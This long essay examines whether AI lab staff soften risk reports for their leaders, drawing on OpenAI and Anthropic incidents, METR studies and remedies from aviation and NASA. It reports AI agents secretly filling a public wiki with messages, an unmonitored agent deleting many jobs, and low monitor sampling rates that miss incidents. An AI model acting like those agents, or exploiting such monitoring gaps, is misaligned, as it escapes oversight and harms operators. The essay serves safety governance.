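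Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the Reuters story includes employees' statements that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. That goes further than the text Seetharaman and Satter published on September 4, which reports resistance to a wider investigation. The difference matters because such resistance could come from a lawyer worried about how a court would view a broader inquiry, without any executive telling staff to be silent.

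If the sources are right, the company's leaders already knew about the wiki, so the decision not to announce it wasn't upward distortion. The alleged resistance to a wider probe would have affected what leaders learned next, but it would have been open, so people could describe it to a journalist. An example of anticipatory compliance would be investigators proposing a narrow inquiry from the start because they expected the lawyers to object. Nobody has reported that, and it would be much harder to discover.

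OpenAI gave other reasons for its silence. It said the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so didn't belong in that report. It also considered the incident similar to others it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosure. These reasons are partly fair, since filling a little-used public wiki with messages is less serious than breaking into a company. But a lab could cite similarity to past disclosures to leave out almost any repeated failure, including one that was becoming more frequent.

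OpenAI also reported the wiki incident to the European Commission, which enforces a legal duty to report serious incidents, although the Commission wouldn't say when the report arrived. In the statement quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, the company said it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents. Standards would also help inside the company, because without them employees have to decide for themselves what counts as an incident, and what their leaders chose to announce last time is an obvious guide.

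### A switch that also turned off the log

Anthropic's incidents look more like missed detection. US congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote to the company's chief executive that, by Anthropic's own account, one of its models was involved in a security incident in April that went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started reviewing its evaluation records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents.

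Casar inferred that Anthropic's own systems might never have caught the three incidents. He also complained that the company hadn't fully answered his questions about when staff must escalate an incident to its leaders, or whether anyone had seen unusual activity before July 23. Until it answers them, outsiders can't rule out that someone noticed something and didn't report it. But there were only three incidents in 141,006 runs, about one in 47,000, so it is plausible that nobody noticed.

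Anthropic's routine monitoring also covers only a small sample of some kinds of internal traffic. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) puts the rate at 0.2% for the part where the cybersecurity incidents behind a raised risk rating took place. If the sampling is random, the monitor has about an 18% chance of reading any of an incident spread over 100 exchanges, and it must then recognize the incident. A company may choose a low rate because monitoring is expensive or because nobody is eager to find more incidents, and the rate alone would not show which.

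The largest failure in the August report involved filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters didn't run on traffic from the platforms that outside contractors use to rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic acknowledged that many of the vendors' checks weren't good enough to stop someone with dangerous intentions.

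A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging of anything they would have flagged. The Next Web explains that Anthropic could find such traffic later only by going back to the raw transcripts. Reviewers who checked the usual reports would therefore have found nothing wrong. In terms of the four filters, the first let nothing through, so everyone after it had nothing to report, however honest they were.

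After learning of the gap, Anthropic had one of its models search every message people sent during those eleven months. The search marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but said the discovery made it think similar undetected problems were more likely to exist.

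The gap was still open when Anthropic published its February risk report, which rated the relevant biological risk as very low. Anthropic has since changed that rating to low, and says that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". A writer who wanted a reassuring result could leave out an awkward part of the business when deciding what a report will cover. There is no evidence that anyone did so here. The contractor platforms may just have seemed like office infrastructure, which people tend to overlook when they think about terrorism.

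Another incident was discovered only because of the damage it did. An employee whose use of AI wasn't monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks it was trying to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but can't confirm this because no monitoring record exists. thezvi also describes how misconfigured filters let unwanted transcripts into Anthropic's training data for several generations of models before anyone noticed. One cause Anthropic listed was poor communication between teams about what kind of filtering they wanted. That could in principle include someone softening a warning, but Anthropic's description doesn't mention this.

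Anthropic didn't have to tell the public about most of this. It said it disclosed the failures partly so other developers would check for the same gaps. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Thezvi found the report moderately reassuring, on the assumption that Anthropic wasn't leaving out the worst incidents.

Anthropic had its model Mythos 5 compare a draft of one of its risk reports with internal documents and messages, and published the resulting review. The review called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident, one of the most informative about how its models behave, when it could have published a less detailed version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but kept the incident redacted.

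## Does shading always make risk look smaller, and how can it be told from honest error?

At NASA, the softened reports made a danger look smaller than it was, and most worries about AI labs are also about understated risk. But some leaders are known for warning about AI, and some make money by selling powerful models, so their staff could instead make risks look larger than they are.

A yes-man can overstate risk as easily as understate it. In the worked example, an evaluator whose tests gave a danger score of 60 reported 30, because the boss seemed to believe 20. If the tests instead give 20 and the boss seems to believe 60, an honest evaluator reports 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 60 = 30, while a conforming one reports 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 60 = 50. The conforming report is above the company's threshold of 40, so the company adds safeguards it doesn't need. This is usually less harmful than missing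 a real danger, but staff who have experienced several false alarms may ignore a real one.

An evaluator at an AI lab may not know which way to shade a report. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named AI's growing role in building its own successors as his first concern, according to Brinsa. An evaluator who had read that might expect leaders to welcome a high estimate of AI's effect on research. But a high enough estimate would also put the company over one of its own thresholds, and someone would have to respond. If half the staff guess one way and half the other, their errors may cancel out in a survey average, though each report would still be wrong.

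### Do AI labs exaggerate danger?

Many critics think AI companies have a commercial reason to sound frightened. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really telling investors how important their own work is. *Anthropic’s new Mythos model* quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it uses fear to win rules that favor it over competitors. The Bloomberg writer Matt Levine calls this "business negging", after the practice of making negative remarks to attract someone.

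The critics also make a technical argument about Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic presented as unusually good at finding security flaws and did not release to the public. *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* describes a test in which eight existing models all found one of the bugs Mythos had found, and quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier: "You don’t need Mythos to find the vulnerabilities they found."

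The more help the eight models got, the less that test shows, because a bug is easier to find when someone has pointed to the right code. If models that anyone can use already find such flaws, Anthropic exaggerated how special Mythos was, but the world's software is also in more danger than if only Mythos could find them.

Alexander (2026) replies in detail from outside the industry in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, and more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 10% or higher. Alexander adds that the leaders now giving these warnings were already giving them before they had companies.

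This is good evidence against the claim that the companies invented the fear to sell products, but it doesn't show that their staff estimate danger accurately. Staff can easily guess the opinion of a leader who has worried about AI for 15 years, and they can shade their reports toward a sincere belief as readily as toward a sales pitch.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security, and OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Delaying a model would be an expensive way to advertise it, though neither company said how much a delay costs.

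Anthropic doesn't seem to have exaggerated how much AI had sped up research, the one question on which an outside evaluator saw the internal data. If anything, its public wording in August understated the speed-up. Outsiders had expected a smaller one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

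### Developers who felt faster and were slower

People can also overestimate AI when they have no leader to please. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI tools.

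Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterward, they thought it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

These were open-source programmers, with no executive who wanted a flattering result. Perhaps watching a model write code is less tiring than writing it, and people mistake the ease for speed. Whatever the reason, anyone who finds that a lab's staff overrate their own model should consider this kind of honest mistake before suspecting them of trying to please their boss.

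AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown itself is out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for developers from the original trial, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. The real gain was probably larger, because some developers refused to join when they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they held back tasks for the same reason. The gap between how fast people felt and how fast they were is harder to update, because as of May 2026 METR knew of no other study that had compared the two in the same group.

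### Twelve times faster, or twice?

In October 2026, Anthropic employees voted by emoji in informal Slack polls on how much the company's most capable internal model sped up their work. Brinsa reports that the average answer was about 12 times. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the staff exaggerated sixfold. An employee who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and ten quick experiments may all fail. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a rough formula for how much faster employees would speed up AI progress. If every employee worked *X* times faster at everything, with the same computing power, research would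 go about *X*^0.55 times faster. Research accounts for roughly two-thirds of AI progress and bigger training runs for the rest, so overall progress would speed up by a factor of ⅔ × *X*^0.55 + ⅓.

Redwood Research is unsure of the exponent and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. A higher exponent means progress depends more on people's work and less on computing power.

| Speed-up in employees' work | Overall progress, exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
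|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2.1 times |
| 12 times | 1.7 times | 2.9 times | 4.1 times |

So even if the staff did work 12 times faster, overall progress might only have doubled. METR also compared against a period when employees already had some help from AI, whereas the voters were presumably comparing against having no AI at all.

The 12 is probably still too high as a measure of how much more the employees achieved. Suppose a researcher does in one week what would have taken 12 weeks by hand, but nine of those weeks would have gone into charts and dashboards she would never have bothered to make by hand. She can truthfully say she worked 12 times faster, but she got only about three times as much useful work done. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly outside the big labs, the median respondent reported working three times faster but producing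 only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked.

A few enthusiasts can also raise an average a lot. If nine people answer 4 and one answers 84, the average is 12. This seems to have happened on a smaller scale with an earlier model, Opus 4.5. Anthropic's heaviest users reported a median gain of two times and a mean of over three, according to a LessWrong post by wunan.

The polls could contain some shading too. Slack normally shows who reacted to a message, so employees could probably see how their colleagues voted. The company's leaders had also said that AI was speeding up its research. Nobody has published results from a secret ballot for comparison.

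Anthropic had published a similar figure in the spring, when its system card for Mythos Preview reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Redwood Research thought the gain was closer to 1.5-fold by Redwood's own definition, and complained that Anthropic hadn't defined productivity. But Anthropic also wrote that the gain would have to be roughly ten times larger to double its overall progress, while Redwood's formula suggests that a gain of a little over fivefold would be enough. If both criticisms are right, Anthropic overstated how much AI was helping its staff and understated how close that help brought it to its threshold. The second error would have mattered more for the risk assessment, and would have made the risk look smaller.

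### Are AI lab employees too outspoken for this?

Staff at AI labs complain about their industry in public far more than most employees do. On July 28, 2026, many of them published "Pacing the Frontier", a request for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list that day with 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. People willing to sign it might seem unlikely to soften a test result.

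But signing didn't require anyone to disagree with the boss. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, signed, so an employee who wanted to please him had a reason to sign too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, and OpenAI put out its own statement in support, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter didn't ask any company to slow down at the time.

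Even so, 267 of the signatories (24%) withheld their names. An earlier letter backed Anthropic in a dispute with the US defense secretary. More than 450 Google and OpenAI employees signed it, and about half withheld their names, according to Engadget. Employees may hide their names more often when their own leaders haven't endorsed the cause. But the letters differed in other ways. Almost 400 of the earlier signatures came from Google, and criticizing the military may have felt riskier than asking for government help. Some people may also fear strangers more than managers. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes a wave of aggressive online attacks on former employees and others who warn about AI.

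The Axios story from November 2026 is better evidence of dissent, because the people in it did criticize their leaders. More than two dozen sources told Mills about debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, where many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the companies should stop training new models. Employees also said they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety, and several felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

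If those executives are out of touch, staff may have told them plainly and failed to persuade them, or the warnings may have become milder on the way up. An employee who is blunt with a reporter may still be careful in a report that a manager will read. The story doesn't include what these people had written at work.

Dissenting in a risk report is also more isolating than signing a letter about the future of AI, where the signer joins more than a thousand others and accuses nobody. An evaluator who writes that a manager's summary misrepresents a recent test has to contradict a particular person, probably alone, and then keep working with them.

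The people most willing to do this may not stay. Jacob Coxon signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee and announced in September, after four months at the company, that he was quitting over the existential risk from AI. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, treats the resignation as part of a media panic that distracts from the collapse of ordinary regulation. Coxon's departure doesn't show that he had trouble speaking up at work, but a company that loses people like him could end up with fewer employees who speak up, even if no one who stays changes their behavior.

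Suppose five people on a team of 20 would openly challenge a softened report, and three randomly chosen members review each draft. The chance that at least one of the five reviews a draft is 60%. If three of the five resign and more agreeable people replace them, the chance falls to 28%. A lab can also gain dissenters, because a reputation for caution may attract applicants who worry about AI and are happy to say so. There is no public count of how many dissenters each lab gains and loses.

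### How to tell shading from other errors

A large set of judgments can reveal more than a single wrong report, because different causes of error should respond differently when circumstances change.

| Cause of error | Which way the errors lean | If answers become anonymous | If staff learn that the leader wants the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Both ways | No change | No change |
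| Inexperience | Often one way, such as missing what a model can do | No change | No change |
| Deadlines | Toward the answer that takes the least extra work | Little change | Little change |
| Deliberate shading | Toward the leader's view | Errors shrink | Errors change direction |
| Shading that the writer believes is honest | Toward the leader's view | Perhaps no change | Errors change direction |

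The direction of the errors is the easiest thing to check. Suppose someone independently rechecks every judgment in a year's reports and finds 12 errors, 10 of which favored the answer leaders wanted. If honest errors were equally likely to go either way, 10 or more of the 12 would favor the leaders' answer only about 2% of the time. The person has to recheck every judgment, because rechecking only the reassuring ones would itself produce a lopsided result. Even then, the test rules out only random noise, because honest errors can also lean heavily one way, as they did among the developers in METR's trial, who had no leader to please.

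Comparing anonymous answers with named ones gives better evidence of motive. A lab could randomly assign half its staff to sign their answers and half to answer anonymously. If 50% of the anonymous group and 30% of the named group say that a model has crossed a threshold, the lab would need about 90 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A survey of 16, like the one Anthropic ran for Opus 4.6, is much too small. Finding no difference wouldn't rule out shading, because someone who has come to believe a shaded answer will also give it anonymously, and staff may not trust the promise of anonymity, particularly on a small team.

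A difference between two groups' answers can be hard to interpret when the right answer is unknown. In the survey of 349 technical workers, METR found that its own employees reported smaller gains in value from AI than any other subgroup. METR suggests that its employees may have answered more accurately because they knew from its earlier research that people overestimate such gains. Or they may have overcorrected in response to that research, do different kinds of work, or be less able to switch to tasks where AI helps most. METR weakly favors the first explanation.

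It doesn't list shading as an explanation, but shading would also fit. METR is well known for showing that people overrate AI's help, and an employee could easily guess which answer would suit its reputation. METR could check the estimates by timing its staff on tasks with and without AI. If their low estimates were accurate, the staff would simply be better judges than everyone else. If the estimates were too low, METR would still have to work out whether its staff had overcorrected for the known bias or were shading their answers toward their employer's view.

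A lab could test whether evaluators' judgments shift toward what the leader wants by asking them to rescore old test results after the chief executive gives a speech or is replaced. The evidence would be the same, so new data couldn't explain a change in scores. But what evaluators had learned since could also change their scores, and some would remember their first answers.

Labs could also make use of their leaders wanting different things in different settings. They could randomly split staff into two groups and ask both to rate how capable a model is from the same transcripts of its work. They would tell one group that the ratings are for a product announcement and the other that they are for a risk report. Mistakes from inexperience should be much the same in both groups. If the product group rates the model higher, the staff are adjusting their answers to what they think each audience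 hopes to hear.

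## Which changes inside an organization make reports more accurate?

If a lab ran these experiments and found that its staff were shading their judgments, it could try several remedies. Most come from other fields, and no AI lab appears to have published a test of whether any of them makes its risk reports more accurate. The remedies also address different causes. Anonymity may help someone who is afraid to say what they think, but it does little for someone who has already convinced themselves that the reassuring answer is right.

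### Write first, talk later

The easiest remedy is for leaders not to say what they expect until staff have recorded their own views. Wilks found that auditors skewed their reading of the evidence further toward a partner's opinion when they heard it early, which is a good reason to think that timing matters. Staff should also write down their estimates before discussing them, because colleagues can pass on the boss's opinion too.

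This can matter more than how many people a lab asks. Suppose each person's estimate of a probability is typically off by 20 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the average of 16 estimates is typically off by 5 points, and the average of 60 by about 2.6. But if everyone has picked up the same hints from an executive, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3 as a result, the average of 16 is typically off by 11.7 points and the average of 60 by 11.2, so even surveying the whole company would add little.

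Keeping quiet about what they want doesn't help executives much if everyone knows when the launch is. One solution is to separate the risk assessment from the launch. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the regular risk reports aren't tied to new models, so the people writing them often have no particular launch to protect with a reassuring answer. The separation is incomplete, because Anthropic must still publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. In 2024, it also lengthened the interval between its main evaluations from three months to six, after finding that the shorter interval made teams prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing.

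Evaluators can also hide the results from themselves. Particle physicists often do this, in a practice called blind analysis, by concealing the final number until they have decided how to treat the data. The invented evaluator from earlier could have asked a colleague to hold the totals while someone checked the grading of all 50 tasks in both runs. The checker would still have found the six doubtful grades, along with any mistakes in the other direction, without knowing whether a correction moved the score across the 60% mark. This takes very little extra work, but it can't help with a test that nobody runs, such as one that requires better tools an evaluator decides not to build.

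### Bad news by computer

In a laboratory experiment described in *Straight Talk* (Sussman and Sproull, 1999), 117 participants gave good or bad news to someone posing as a student who was secretly working with the experimenters. The news was supposed to matter to the recipient. Participants who used a computer distorted bad news less and felt more comfortable than those who spoke on the phone or face to face. The medium didn't affect how accurately people passed on good news.

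Hiding the other person's face can't fully explain why the computer helped, since the phone hides it too. Perhaps people soften bad news when they expect to hear an immediate reaction. If so, an evaluator should send executives the written findings before briefing them in person.

The student had no power over the participants, though. A message to a boss also leaves a record, so writing might reduce embarrassment while increasing fear. Anonymity is meant to reduce that fear, but on a team of eight everyone may recognize who wrote a comment.

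Survey researchers have a partial solution called randomized response. Each person secretly flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails, so nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" came from the coin. If 36 of 60 people say yes, about 30 of those answers came from the coin. The other 6 came from the roughly 30 people who answered truthfully, which gives an estimate of 20%. That estimate is very noisy. With 60 people, the true share could easily be anywhere from zero to 45%, so the method is nearly useless for the small groups that need it most.

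Anthropic lets staff report possible violations of its scaling policy anonymously. Staff can choose who receives the report, including at least one executive who doesn't work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports, substantiated or not. According to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, the procedure covers only suspected breaches of the scaling policy and isn't a complete whistleblowing policy.

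That could be a problem for someone worried about shading, because a slanted report may not break any rule. The policy says Anthropic intends its risk reports to be "direct, candid, and informative", so an employee could argue that a slanted one falls short, but few people would file a formal complaint on that basis. A change Anthropic made public in March 2026 may be more useful, since it lets staff make informal inquiries about possible violations. The company also has a general forum for safety concerns, according to its page on voluntary commitments.

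### Paying people to be right

In Prendergast's model, employees imitate the boss because nobody ever learns the truth. When the truth comes out, a company can reward people for predicting it. Some companies have done this with *prediction markets*, in which employees trade contracts that pay out if, for example, a project finishes on time. If a contract that pays one dollar sells for 70 cents, the traders collectively think the event is about 70% likely.

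*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) examines prediction markets at Google, Ford and a third company. The markets' prices were well calibrated, meaning that events priced at 70% happened about 70% of the time, despite small numbers of traders, weak incentives and people with ulterior motives. At Ford, the market's forecasts of weekly vehicle sales had a mean squared error 25% lower than those of the company's experts, according to the extract in Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015). Squaring exaggerates differences, so the market's typical error was about 13% smaller. A gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if the market were no better than the experts.

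Employees who traded in Google's internal prediction markets were too optimistic about the company. In *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) found that new employees tended to be optimistic and that the optimistic bias was stronger on days when Google's stock rose. People who sat within a few feet of each other also traded alike. According to a passage quoted by Inkling Markets (2008), which sold prediction-market software, the optimism was greater about things employees controlled, such as whether a project would finish on time.

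Traders' optimism about their own company is a problem for a safety team, which would mostly want to ask about its own company's work. The optimism was probably sincere, since traders gained more from accurate bets than from optimistic ones. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that the biases generally shrank over time, as experienced traders bet against them and less skilled ones left. A lab that started a market the month before a launch wouldn't have time for that to happen.

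Accurate forecasts may also be unwelcome. Information Transfer Economics (2015) relays a comment by the economist Robin Hanson that the companies in the study had discontinued their markets, and Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes the record of corporate markets as mixed. A manager who has promised a project by June has little to gain from a public market price that implies it will finish in September, though a company may also close a market for ordinary reasons, such as the effort of running it.

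A lab can't score forecasts of a rare catastrophe, so it would have to ask for forecasts of nearer events, such as whether outside testers will get past a safeguard within 60 days of release.

### Forgiving people who report their mistakes

The person who knows most about an incident is often the one who caused it, and may be reluctant to report it for fear of punishment. The United States has used the Aviation Safety Reporting System to address this problem since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration funds the system, but NASA collects the reports because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

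The reports have uncovered hazards that no one would have found by counting crashes, but they can't show how common a hazard is. Pilots have the most reason to file when they think somebody else noticed the mistake, so the reports probably overrepresent errors that were likely to be discovered anyway.

A similar scheme at an AI lab might encourage an employee to admit leaving an agent running unmonitored. It would help less in a case like OpenAI's in June 2026, because the on-call staff who let an evaluation continue may not have thought they were making a mistake. A lab would also need someone like NASA to receive the reports, since staff may not believe a promise of confidentiality from a department that advises on whom to fire.

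### An engineer who can say no

Before the Challenger disaster, one NASA manager could both impose a launch constraint and waive it. After a second shuttle, Columbia, broke apart on its way back to Earth in 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority to control the shuttle's technical requirements and approve any waivers. The authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule, and NASA headquarters would fund it directly, so its engineers could tell a program to stop without depending on that program for their budget.

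NASA gave technical staff more independence, which mattered in 2006, when the agency's chief engineer and its head of safety both declined to recommend launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still break off the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, but one successful flight is very weak evidence of who was right.

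The two officials had put their objection on record, and Griffin knew he was overruling them. In 1986, the equivalent disagreement never reached the people above Marshall. A separate authority seems to have helped bad news reach leaders, though it didn't determine how they responded. Nor did it fix NASA's other problems. In 2005, seven members of the group that checked NASA's response to the Columbia report had added their own statement saying they were disappointed in the agency's leadership.

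At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer resembles this authority in some respects. The officer approves decisions about developing and releasing models, interprets the policy and receives complaints about violations. But the policy doesn't require the officer to be independent of the people responsible for products or schedules. Because the officer and the chief executive make the final decision on a risk report together, they might never record a disagreement.

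### Leaders who ask for criticism

In *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (2014), Barzallo Salazar and colleagues randomly assigned 55 medical students to a simulated operation with a surgeon who either encouraged or discouraged speaking up. When the surgeon later made a scripted error, 82% of the encouraged students spoke up, compared with 30% of the discouraged students.

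The experiment comparing an encouraging surgeon with a discouraging one provides unusually direct evidence, because it recorded what people said rather than how safe they felt. But without a surgeon who was merely polite, it doesn't show how much encouragement adds to ordinary politeness. The error was also clear, whereas an evaluator with an ambiguous score has to decide whether there is anything to speak up about.

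Leaders who share criticism they have received may encourage openness for longer than leaders who only ask for it. *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain* (Coutifaris and Grant, 2022) describes a field experiment that randomly assigned some leaders to ask their teams for feedback and others to tell their teams about criticism they had already received. A year later, teams felt safer speaking openly if their leader had shared criticism, but not if the leader had only asked for it. An executive could similarly tell staff about a safety objection that delayed a launch and explain why the objection was right. The experiment measured how people felt about speaking, so it doesn't show whether the teams' reports became more accurate.

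### Critics on the payroll

A lab can also assign someone to disagree. This makes criticism less awkward, because people are less likely to resent a critic for doing what the company asked, but it may also make the criticism easier to dismiss. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that groups came up with more and better solutions when one member really disagreed than when someone only played the part.

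Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team comes closer to independent review, because it examines the evidence and reaches its own conclusions. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the chance that the company's models would act harmfully on their own. It was published in October 2025 with a signed review by two members of the team. Bowman said in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the reviewers had the same information as the writers, checked the facts and did their own analysis of many of the results.

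The reviewers agreed that the risk was very low but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. The writers didn't accept every criticism and published the report without waiting for everyone to agree. Readers can therefore see the disagreement, which a single negotiated text would have hidden. According to Bowman and colleagues, the drafting and reviews also led Anthropic to revise its account of how models might cause harm and to change some of its training.

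The reviewers and writers also worked together over several rounds of revision. This probably improved the report, but people who have spent months fixing a document may find it harder to reject its conclusion. A related weakness in Anthropic's current policy is that internal critics comment on a draft, so most of them know the preferred answer before they look at the evidence. The chief executive and the board do see their comments, however. For Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also received a draft of the internal team's review, which would have made it harder for anyone to tone the review down unnoticed.

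Critics also need time. Anthropic now reviews a new model's risks before employees start using it widely, but thezvi notes that this early review is much shorter than the one before a public release and consists mostly of discussions among key stakeholders. Separate written estimates would probably help most in short meetings of people with a stake in the answer.

### Two hundred readers

According to Friedrich, people adjust their behavior to the reactions they expect. Someone writing a report may expect reactions from colleagues as well as executives. An evaluator has a reason not to slant a report if they know that the people who ran the tests will read the final version.

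When Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6, it let its technical employees read the passages cut from the public version and asked the internal reviewers whether the cuts were appropriate. Anthropic says it also shared the redacted parts of its Mythos Preview report with technical staff. In its scaling policy, the company originally promised to show fully unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular security clearance. Since July 2026, it has promised to show them to at least 200 employees and to give the rest of the regular-clearance staff a version with minimal redactions. The company said some information was too sensitive to share so widely, especially as its workforce grew.

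If a report has 200 readers and each has a 1% chance of noticing a slanted passage and objecting, the chance that at least one will object is 87%, compared with 18% for 20 readers. But people in a large group may assume that somebody else will complain. If that cuts each reader's chance to 0.2%, the chance that at least one of the 200 will object falls to 33%.

The policy doesn't specify how Anthropic chooses the 200 readers. The list would be much less useful if it left out the people who ran the evaluations. Under the policy, these readers are due the *final* report, so some may see it only after the chief executive has approved it. They could still correct the next report, or point out that the public version leaves out something important.

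OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which the company is now rewriting, offered employees less. They could ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. An employee who read only the summary would have had trouble telling whether someone had shaded it. OpenAI's newer process for reporting safety issues could bring in information that a summary leaves out.

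### Redesigning a staff survey

A lab might combine some of these remedies in a survey like Anthropic's, which asked whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR had already recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and finer answer options. The rest of this example design, including its numbers, is invented.

Someone outside the evaluation team randomly picks 60 employees to survey from those who have used the model for at least 20 hours. Before anyone answers, the same person randomly picks 12 of the 60 for follow-up interviews, so that the lab can't question only the people with worrying answers. Executives agree not to discuss the likely result until the survey closes.

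Each participant reads the definition of the threshold and answers two questions that check whether they understood it. Working alone, they then estimate the probability, from 0% to 100%, that the model will meet the threshold within three months. The form identifies them only by a code. Afterward they debate the forecast as a group, and each enters a second estimate. The people making the decision see every answer from both rounds.

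Suppose that in the first round 30 people put the chance at 2%, 20 at 15% and 10 at 60%. If the survey had offered only "likely" and "unlikely", 50 of the 60 would have chosen "unlikely". The average is 16%, but the median is 8.5%. If the lab requires more safeguards whenever the chance is above 10%, it would add them if it used the average but not if it used the median. Both are reasonable summaries, so the lab has to choose one before it sees the answers.

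Participants also forecast a few events that the lab can check three months later, such as whether the model will complete at least half of a new set of week-long tasks. The lab scores each forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes the chance is 30% can expect a score of 0.21 if they say so, and 0.25 if they say 10% to please an executive.

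The scoring penalizes small changes much less. Someone who believes the chance is 12% and says 8% can expect to score only 0.0016 worse, which no one would notice over a handful of forecasts. But if enough people did this on the main question, they could move the survey's result below the 10% line.

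## Can outsiders detect shading when every procedure was followed?

An auditor of that invented survey would find 60 completed forms, a randomly chosen list of people to interview and a rule for summarizing the answers, but nothing to show that some staff had written 8% when they believed 12%. The paperwork for the invented cyberattack test, with its two scores, would look just as complete.

A compliance check compares what people did with what the rules required. It catches skipped steps well, because a missing test log or signature is easy to spot. But someone who shades a report completes every step, and safety frameworks rarely have a rule about which of two test runs a report should describe in its first sentence. To object, an auditor would have to argue that the evaluator's judgment was unreasonable, and when a result is near a threshold, more than one judgment is usually reasonable.

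An outsider can instead redo the assessment and compare conclusions, which is more useful because it can catch a wrong answer whatever caused it. But if the two conclusions differ, the outsider still won't know whether the lab's staff shaded their report to please their leaders, made a mistake or were right.

### What would an outsider need to see?

Raw results are probably the most useful evidence for outsiders. In the cyberattack example, an outsider would see from the logs that the evaluator had rechecked only the unwelcome score, and could regrade both runs without proving anything about motives.

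Drafts can show when a conclusion became softer. Suppose Tuesday's draft of a report says the team "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a threshold, Thursday's says it "found no clear evidence" that it has, and nobody ran any tests in between. Somebody should be able to explain the change, and the reason may be a good one, such as a colleague pointing out that the first draft was alarmist. But drafts won't show the change if the writer softened the conclusion before writing the first one. And if staff know that outsiders will read their drafts, they may start to settle the wording in conversation.

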